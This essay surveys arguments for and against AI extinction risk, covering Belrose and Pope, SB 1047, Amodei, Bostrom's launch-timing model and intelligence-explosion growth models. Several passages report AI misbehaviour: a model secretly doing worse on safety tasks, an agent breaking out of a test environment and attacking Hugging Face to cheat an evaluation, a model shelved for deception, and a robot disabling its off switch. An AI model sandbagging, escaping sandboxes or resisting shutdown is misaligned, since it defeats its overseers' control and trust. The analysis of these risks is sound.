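Belrose and Pope pointed out that a developer can read and change every number in a neural network, choose all its inputs, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment. Parents and teachers can only reward and punish a child from outside, and most children still grow up to be reasonably kind. Belrose and Pope inferred that developers' much more powerful tools should work much better.

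They also argued that training shapes a model's motives directly. The usual method, gradient descent, works out how the error L on the training examples would change if each weight w changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. If a model were secretly planning to kill its developers, they argued, the plan would use circuitry that could be doing something useful. Gradient descent would take it apart and rebuild it into something that improves performance.

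Finally, they thought that a model learns human values early. Children pick up their society's values within a few years, so these values can't be very complicated, and language models already make moral judgements that mostly agree with common sense. A model should therefore understand right and wrong well before it can invent technologies or copy itself, and it would protect people even if it stopped taking orders.

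Their critics replied that having access to a network is different from understanding it. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* grants that having the weights is a reason for hope, but argues that slow progress in working out what they mean undermines that hope. Byrnes gives an example in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably soon explain why, but it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why a language model answers "apple" where one would expect "banana".

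If a secret plan makes no difference to the model's answers in training, removing it does not by itself reduce the error, so gradient descent does not directly favour removing it. Belrose and Pope can answer that the plan still wastes circuitry, but this matters only if the model is short of capacity. A model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to misbehave later would score well, and training would then reinforce the scheming along with the good behaviour. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* makes a similar objection to using human ratings. The ratings select for systems whose outputs people like, but people might not like the systems themselves if they could see how they work.

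An AI could also learn what people value without caring about it, just as the chess robot could learn that cruelty is wrong and go on playing chess. Belrose and Pope answer this objection better than earlier optimists did. Byrnes himself notes that a language model, after its first stage of training, produces the text it predicts, with no clear line between its predictions and its goals. If such a model has learned how a decent person would answer, it will often give that answer. Byrnes finds many of Belrose and Pope's claims plausible for AI that companies train this way, though he finds some pessimistic accounts plausible too.

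He thinks the most powerful AI will be different. It might learn all the time, as people do, so that reading the morning newspaper would change its weights and put yesterday's safety tests in doubt. A person can also keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning erasing it. Belrose said the argument should hold wherever developers use their access to the weights to align a system, not only for language models.

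Even if Belrose and Pope are right about the engineering, somebody might choose not to use the solution. Byrnes expects people to build machines that badly want something, because people themselves badly want things, such as victory in a war or a lot of money. Others may come to think that building obedient minds is cruel. Whether obedient machines could protect everyone from machines that aren't obedient depends on whether attack is easier than defence. LeCun expects the good side to win because it is larger and richer. Byrnes leans towards pessimism, but admits that reasonable people can disagree.

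Combining LeCun's reasons with Belrose and Pope's does not make a stronger case, because someone persuaded by one side has less reason to believe the other. Belrose and Pope take their evidence mostly from language models, which LeCun considers unsafe, and LeCun trusts a design that nobody had built when he began defending it.

### Andreessen's category error

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He argued that animals want to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them to compete, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He thought AI no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

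This argument is a stronger form of the one LeCun and Zador made in 2019, and it has the same weakness. The extinction argument only requires a machine to have a goal in the sense that the chess program Stockfish has one and a toaster doesn't. LeCun's design explicitly gives the machine the goal of keeping its intrinsic cost low. He also predicts in his 2022 paper that such agents "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions", a claim Andreessen would presumably reject as a category error.

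Andreessen also complained that the people warning of extinction had no testable hypothesis and could not say what would prove them wrong. His demand for a testable hypothesis was reasonable in 2023, when most of the argument was about machines that did not exist. By 2026 developers could at least test whether a capable model does what they ask.

### What a failed test would show

Suppose a developer gives a language model pairs of equally hard coding tasks, and describes one in each pair as safety research and the other as research into making AI more capable. The model does worse on the safety tasks and doesn't mention it.

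This would be a problem whether or not the model is alive. Andreessen and Mitchell could object to any talk of its motives, but a developer who relied on the model for safety research would still have the same trouble.

The quality of GPT-6 Astra's work depended on what the work was for, and the model hid the difference. That is a problem for a developer who relies on it for safety research, whether or not the model is alive, and even if "doubts" is only a manner of speaking, as Andreessen and Mitchell could say.

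But the model might have held back because the work conflicted with values it had learned, for instance if the task was to help other models deceive people. In that case, it would have learned something like human morality, as they predicted. They treated good values as a backup in case control failed, but here those values would make the model harder to control, because it acted on them in secret.

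LeCun can point out that GPT-6 Astra is a language model, the kind of system he has always called unsafe, so its faults are no evidence against his own design, though they don't support it either. Another case gives some support to his claim that companies will hold back dangerous machines. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

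His claim that people will stop if they can't make a machine safe would also be tested, because the developer would have to decide whether to hold the model back while its competitors released theirs.

A failure like this would be evidence mainly about step 3 of the extinction argument, because it would show that the developer could not reliably give the model the motives the developer wanted. It would be much weaker evidence about step 4, since doing poor work on a coding task takes far less ability than overcoming human resistance. Testing one model also could not show whether the problem gets worse as models improve, so the developer would have to test several generations. Even then, a later model that passed might have become honest or might have learned to recognise the test.

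### SB 1047

California's legislature had to decide how much to rely on such reassurances when it considered Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill.

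Some opponents of the bill thought the danger was speculative. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Mitchell had made a similar complaint in Toronto. Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying technology, which he compared to an electric motor that can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

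Others opposed the bill because they expected powerful AI to do a great deal of good and stay under human control. Andreessen's firm campaigned against it, and he had already argued in his 2023 essay that the real danger was failing to build AI fast enough. LeCun used both kinds of argument, calling existential risk an illusion and warning that regulating research would wreck the field. In his Harvard lecture, a month after Wiener introduced the bill, he had written in capital letters that open-source AI must not be regulated out of existence.

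Open-source release is hard to reconcile with LeCun's safety plan. Anyone who downloads a model can alter it, including its guardrails, however firmly the original developers fixed them. LeCun answers that the good side's AI will police the bad side's, so his plan depends on defence being easier than attack. The bill's shutdown switch requirement raised the same problem, because developers can't switch off copies that run on other people's computers. For a company that keeps its model on its own machines, the switch should be little burden if AI is as easy to control as the optimists say.

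Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he did not accept that the danger was too speculative for regulation.

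## From 2024: expecting abundance from superintelligence

LeCun, Belrose and Pope gave reasons for thinking that people could keep control of a superintelligence, but those reasons don't show that it would be worth building. The argument that it would be comes mostly from the heads of the companies trying to build it, who predict cures for most diseases, cheap energy and much longer lives. The size of those benefits is separate from the chance that people survive to enjoy them, and some of the most hopeful forecasts come from people who think the danger is serious.

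### A century of biology in ten years

The most detailed forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. It describes what he thinks could happen "if everything goes right". He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Each copy might be only slightly better than the best people, but millions of them working together would outdo any human organisation at mental work, so his powerful AI is close to superintelligence.

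Amodei doesn't expect such a system to transform the world within days, because progress needs more than intelligence. Biology experiments have to wait for cells and animals to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power lets one predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits limit what people will allow, and the laws of physics set limits that can't be changed.

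Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend four of those years thinking and six waiting for experiments and trials. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the four years to about two weeks, but the project would still take about six years, so faster thinking alone would less than double the pace.

Amodei reaches a tenfold speed-up with a different argument. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so a much larger workforce could pursue them at the same time. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts anyone could fit a century into one year, because some experiments have to be done after others.

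As evidence that talent is the bottleneck, he notes that the same few people often make several such discoveries, and that many came long after they were possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This example may make his case look stronger than it is, because we already know that CRISPR led somewhere. Nobody knows how many other curiosities an AI would have to pursue for nothing. He has a better answer to people who expect clinical trials to make his timeline unrealistic. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

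If he is right, powerful AI would, within its first decade, end most infectious disease, cut cancer by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poor countries, which he thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. He puts the region's income at $2,000 per person, which would grow at that rate to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so catching up would take the full ten years. He is even less confident about politics, and sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy, since it would help both sides of any conflict.

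### Altman and Hassabis on the singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects both intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he attributes this to several self-reinforcing processes. AI helps people to do AI research, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money AI earns pays for more data centres. People would have to make the first million robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could eventually mine the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to make more. As data centres began to build other data centres, the price of intelligence would fall towards the price of electricity.

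Altman's loops might make growth accelerate, but he gives no doubling time, so the speed of that growth is unknown. If a million robots doubled in number every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. But Amodei's limits apply to robots too, because a mine or a power station takes time to open even when labour is free.

Altman also attaches two conditions. Abundant intelligence and energy could give people anything else only with "good governance", and he wants developers to solve the alignment problem before they make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman's essay partly supports this complaint, since it puts abundance after alignment but offers no method for achieving alignment.

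In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected it to be hugely positive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, discusses the remark alongside an incident from the week before. An agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, replied that this was not the singularity, because the models had not set their own goals and OpenAI could still shut them down.

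OpenAI could shut the models down, which is evidence that people can control models of this strength. The fact that the models were pursuing a task people had given them is less reassuring, because the chess robot that disabled its off switch was doing the same. The extinction argument doesn't require a machine to choose its own aims.

The word "singularity" has also taken on a weaker meaning. Altman uses it for a gradual change that has already begun, with ordinary life going on much as before, rather than the sharp break that Kurzweil forecast for 2045. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended a Google conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor afterwards that he used the word for the era we are in. A person can agree with both men and still doubt that superintelligence is near.

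Hassabis expects "radical abundance" and a new renaissance in 10 to 15 years, with personalised medicine, energy from fusion or better solar materials, and eventually travel to the stars. He bases this on a plan to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*. The main evidence is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. He thinks simulation could make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient. Yet in February 2026, more than five years after AlphaFold's breakthrough, the cancer drugs of his company Isomorphic Labs were still in preclinical trials. One would expect this from Amodei's list of limits, because removing one bottleneck leaves the next one in place.

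### Amodei asks for a slowdown

Amodei sounds much more alarmed in his 2026 essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) judged that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He still favoured limited rules, arguing that regulation often backfires and that the danger might not materialise, and he wanted stronger evidence before stronger measures.

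By September, Amodei (2026) was asking the whole industry to slow down, though *We Must Pace the Frontier* repeats his claim that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly building its own successors. In 2024 he had expected such self-improvement to matter less than people imagined. The attack on Hugging Face also frightened him. He thought a swarm of agents with the same motives and more ability might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

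Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic has committed only to giving evaluators this access. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own in November. Amodei believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models capable of deceiving people, whereas the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

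Between 2024 and 2026, Amodei's hopes for medicine hardly changed, but his view of the danger changed a great deal. These positions are consistent. If a good outcome would mean centuries of health for everyone, each percentage point of extinction risk carries a larger expected loss than it would in a poorer future, which is a reason for care. High hopes are also a reason for haste, because people who would have been cured die during any delay.

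### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom, whose 2014 book did most to spread the extinction argument, tries to weigh the risk of extinction against the possible benefits of superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if left alone, since some 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing and disease. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now.

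In his simplest case, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine holds everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. The launch adds to expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

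The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life. If success meant 60 remaining years, the break-even risk would be 33.3%. If it meant Amodei's figure of a 150-year lifespan, a 33-year-old would have 117 years left, and the break-even risk would be about 66%. The formula also treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40, though Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

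The calculation doesn't require optimism about safety. Building superintelligence would pass this test even for somebody who shared MIRI's pessimism and put the chance of extinction at 95%. Bostrom's case for building it therefore differs from LeCun's, because somebody can accept every step of the extinction argument as likely and still think the gamble is worth taking.

The choice between now and never is artificial, though, because people could wait while researchers make the machine safer. In Bostrom's next model, p is the risk today, m is the present death rate (1/40 a year), n is the death rate after success (1/1,400 a year), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The best time to wait is

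t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)],

and if this is zero or negative, the best course is to launch at once. The table shows some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
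| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is 18% after one year, so a launch would then succeed with a probability of 82%. But about 2.5% of people have died in the meantime, so an average person's chance of living to see a good launch is still almost exactly 80%. Waiting longer than a few months gains them nothing. If the risk starts at 50%, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19% and launching is still very dangerous.

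The model probably exaggerates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. The rate is this low because most people alive today are not yet old. Using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the wait from the eight months in the table to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age, but these assumptions still imply a wait of several years.

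Bostrom also considers a version in which safety improves fastest once researchers have the finished system in front of them. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for months or a few years before deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's argument for slowing down in 2026 and not in 2023 follows the same logic. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could move the work to armies or secret programmes, or could become permanent, and he says his models alone don't support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's disclaimer should be taken seriously, but the plan he describes does involve hurrying to build the system.

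### People who are not yet born, and people who were not asked

Counting future generations changes the result because a delay would harm them very little, while extinction would prevent them from ever living. Suppose that waiting a year cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. Among people alive now, about 62 million would die during the wait, and the lower risk would save an expected 8 million, which is 0.1% of 8.2 billion. If a trillion people will live later provided humanity survives, the same 0.1% saves another billion lives in expectation, and waiting is plainly better.

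Bostrom leaves this side of the problem to later work, though he notes that a 2003 paper of his found that even very long delays could be best if they lower existential risk. But the gain from waiting would vanish if nuclear war or an engineered plague had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity during the year. Some philosophers also deny that we owe anything to people who will exist only if we choose to let them, and on their view Bostrom is right to count only the living.

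Consent is harder to put into a formula. A heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a few companies would launch superintelligence on behalf of eight billion people, whose interests differ. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, and so would lose almost nothing from a few years' delay. For somebody with a yearly death rate of 10%, launching at once is the best choice under the formula at any risk below about 48%, if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

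No launch date suits both a dying patient and a 20-year-old. Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier date, and that giving their interests extra weight would bring it forward. He could add that a ban is also imposed on people, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. But a patient who takes an experimental drug endangers nobody else, while launching superintelligence would also endanger the 20-year-old, who cannot refuse. An average gain in life expectancy is not a substitute for that person's consent.

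### Sutton's successors

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes his case without this arithmetic. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for machines to succeed them rather than resist. He gave his reasoning in four steps on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in September 2025: nobody is in charge of humanity and able to decide how the world should run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

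These steps are closer to the extinction argument than to Amodei's forecast. Sutton disagrees with Yudkowsky at the conclusion, about whether the outcome is bad. Like Moravec before him, he suggests that people could see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

Sutton's four steps support a prediction, but they don't show that the predicted outcome would be good. They may not even show that it is inevitable, since governments have sometimes agreed to give up a dangerous technology without a world government to force them. The comparison with children also falls short, because children don't usually cause their parents' deaths, and parents can expect their children to enjoy life and care about some of the same things. A successor that felt nothing and filled the galaxy with calculations of pi would be a poor heir. Sutton could answer that minds able to displace us will probably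 be richer than that, but this answer relies on the claim that intelligence leads to good goals, which the orthogonality thesis denies.

Someone who shares Sutton's view will not find extinction warnings frightening in the usual way, however strong the evidence for steps 1 to 5. Evidence about the machines' inner lives would matter much more to them.

### Who would own the abundance

Even if alignment succeeds and people stay alive and in charge, a machine that can make almost anything may belong to very few of them.

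In his 2024 essay, Amodei argues that people will at first keep their jobs through comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, its capacity is limited, so it makes economic sense to leave people the tasks at which they are least behind. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that comparative advantage no longer protects jobs. If a machine does a job for less than the price of a worker's food, no employer would offer a wage the worker could live on. Amodei suggests a large basic income as part of the solution, and admits that nobody has yet described the rest well.

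Optimists have some replies. Amodei expects markets to make many new treatments cheap everywhere, as they did with mobile phones, which began as a luxury. Altman thinks the world will be getting rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. He also wants superintelligence to be "not too concentrated" in any person, company or country. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has warned of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and of the political influence they would bring, and he and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

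Cheap goods help only people who have some income, and land and energy may stay scarce even when medicine is nearly free. A pledge to donate lets the donor choose who benefits. The remaining option is political redistribution, which abundance makes affordable, but citizens would still have to vote for a share of the wealth and governments would have to collect it.

### Losing influence without a revolt

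In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that citizens would keep the power to do so. Companies now need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore influence these institutions by striking, emigrating or refusing to fight, as well as by voting. As AI takes over each of these roles, the institutions need people less. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case with some governments funded by oil.

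The changes would reinforce each other. Companies with few employees could use their wealth to shape laws, and AI-made media could shape what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually lose their influence permanently, and perhaps the means to survive.

This could happen without the open conflict of step 4, even if every system did exactly what some company or ministry asked of it. Neither LeCun's guardrails nor Belrose and Pope's training methods would help. The scenario is a fuller account of what Bengio and colleagues called passive loss of control, and it is the most serious difficulty for optimists who have concentrated on keeping machines obedient.

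One answer is that people would see it coming and stop it, with AI to advise them. They would have to act while institutions still need them, and political institutions are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Another answer is that rights can outlast economic usefulness, since pensioners do little paid work and keep their incomes and votes. That is true, but pensioners live among workers who hope to retire one day, and nobody knows whether their position would survive in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

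If AI is already moving income from workers to owners, labour's share of national income should be falling. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, and the share has fallen slowly from a peak around 1970. The decline fits the worry about ownership, but it began long before modern AI, so AI can explain at most the latest part of it. The share also measures how income is divided, not how well off people are. If labour's share fell from 50% to 25% while total income quadrupled, workers' pay would double. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about the loss of share, even if workers become richer. Their argument would gain more direct support if governments came to depend less on taxing wages and then took less notice of voters.

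## 2025 and 2026: doubting an intelligence explosion while AI capabilities rise

Altman's self-reinforcing loops and Amodei's fear of AI that builds its own successors both depend on recursive self-improvement. Many people who follow AI closely doubt that the loop will accelerate out of control, or think it will change AI companies much more than the rest of the world. They have had to defend these doubts during two years of very fast progress, in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and outside evaluators found that one leading company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

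### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of the doubters' view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

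They expect this delay because progress in AI involves several processes that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. This last step can be slow, as it was with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, and the big gains came decades later, when they redesigned factories around many small motors. A hospital might likewise buy a diagnostic program in a week but need years to test it, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, even if a better program came out the next month.

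Narayanan and Kapoor also think the debate about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. AI could add to human power in the same way, provided people don't hand that power to the AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. For example, an AI that doubled its intelligence overnight would still need somebody to give it a laboratory or a bank account.

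This is mainly an objection to step 4 of the extinction argument, that a superintelligence could overcome human resistance. But they also call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, which denies step 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy follows from the same reasoning. If the danger comes from how people use AI, society can prepare for misuse and accidents at the point where they would do harm. Email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. They call this resilience, and prefer it to restricting who may have powerful models, because restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed or somebody stole its model.

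Their argument is weak where it claims that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was taking a test, and no customer had adopted it. They could answer that running an agent with a possible route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better security would have stopped the attack. That is reasonable, but then somebody has to control AI inside the laboratory, where researchers adopt new methods almost at once. The argument from slow adoption is therefore weakest for AI research itself, where the intelligence explosion is supposed to begin.

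### The AI 2027 scenario

Also in April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional American AI company. The company's AI takes over all of its coding early in 2027, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

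The two forecasts differ more about what happens once AI can do research than about what AI could do in 2025. Kokotajlo's group expects each improvement to bring the next one sooner, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pace to depend on the world outside the company, even if AI does improve itself.

Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought it was mostly wrong about the effects on society, which he conceded. They see this difference as support for their view that a technology's effects are hard to predict from the technology itself. The accuracy of the technical predictions is also a reason to take seriously his forecasts of capability, which matter most for an intelligence explosion.

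Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo had by then adopted later dates than the scenario's, but he soon began to move them earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for the arrival of AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

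### From delegating a task to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan, who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, replied that they were skipping several steps. He argued that none of these implies the next: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

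An engineer who asks an AI to write some code and then checks it has delegated the task, but AI has automated the task only if nobody needs to check. Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running and noticing when a result looks odd, so a laboratory could automate every task on its list and still need people for the work in between, as Narayanan expects. On the chart, the share of tasks at the highest level of automation was still zero, and he predicts no sudden change even when that share reaches 100%.

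His main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people thought programmers would become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need programmers, and it is unclear whether users have gained much. At Anthropic, engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

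Narayanan adds that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI may make this worse if everybody uses the same few models and gets similar ideas from them. This argument applies better to physics or medicine than to AI research, because a company can test whether a new training method produces a better model.

Narayanan expects AI development to keep needing people, but he thinks a closed loop of self-improvement without them could do harm. He regards the human bottleneck as essential for staying in control, and thinks governments would do better to regulate fully autonomous self-improvement than to set thresholds for computing power. His low estimate of the danger therefore depends partly on people staying in the process, either because they are needed or because the law requires it.

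### What decides whether progress runs away

Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. A simple growth model shows why it might not. Let A be AI capability, and suppose that

dA/dt = k·Aⁿ.

Here k sets the starting pace, and the exponent n sets how strongly current capability affects further progress. If n is 0, capability grows by the same amount every year, which is roughly how Chollet in 2017 described scientific progress. The table starts with A = 1 and uses k = 0.5 a year.

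| Time | n = 0.8 | n = 1 | n = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 years | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With n = 0.8, capability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. With n = 1, it grows by the same percentage each year. With n = 1.2, the percentage keeps rising, and capability becomes infinite after ten years. Real capability can't become infinite, so something the model leaves out would have to limit growth before then. After one year, the highest and lowest of the three capability figures differ by only about 5%, so a single year of data can't settle the argument.

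Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what goes into the exponent when A stands for the efficiency of AI algorithms. Part of it is the effect of past discoveries on future ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this part is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. AI adds a loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research finds better algorithms. By their calculation, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computers if

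return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

They put the first term at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself only if the product of the three terms exceeds 1, so each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, too low for the loop to sustain itself, though they think the loop has been getting stronger.

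The technology writer Ramez Naam drew on the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and concluded that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much wider gap than the factor of 1.7 implied by 9% against 15%. He also argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each advance takes more resources than the last, and that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects AI to advance faster than almost any other technology and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

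Much of the disagreement may come from a number that no company publishes, the share of its research budget that pays for running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the middle term, which is to multiply this share by about 0.15 to 0.3. If the share were 10%, the result would be 1.5% to 3%, which is 5 to 10 times too low for the loop to sustain itself. If it were 60%, the result would be 9% to 18%, which might be enough. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so an estimate from early in the year could be badly out of date.

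The growth model also treats k and n as constants, but both probably change. Buying more computers or hiring more people raises k, which speeds up progress without any self-improvement. The exponent n can fall as AI research runs short of data, computing power for experiments, or people with good judgement. If half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can't improve, then even making the other half free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt". But the model also leaves out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more computers and so weakens the doubters' case.

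### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Five weeks after Naam's essay, the evaluation group METR published the most direct evidence so far. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

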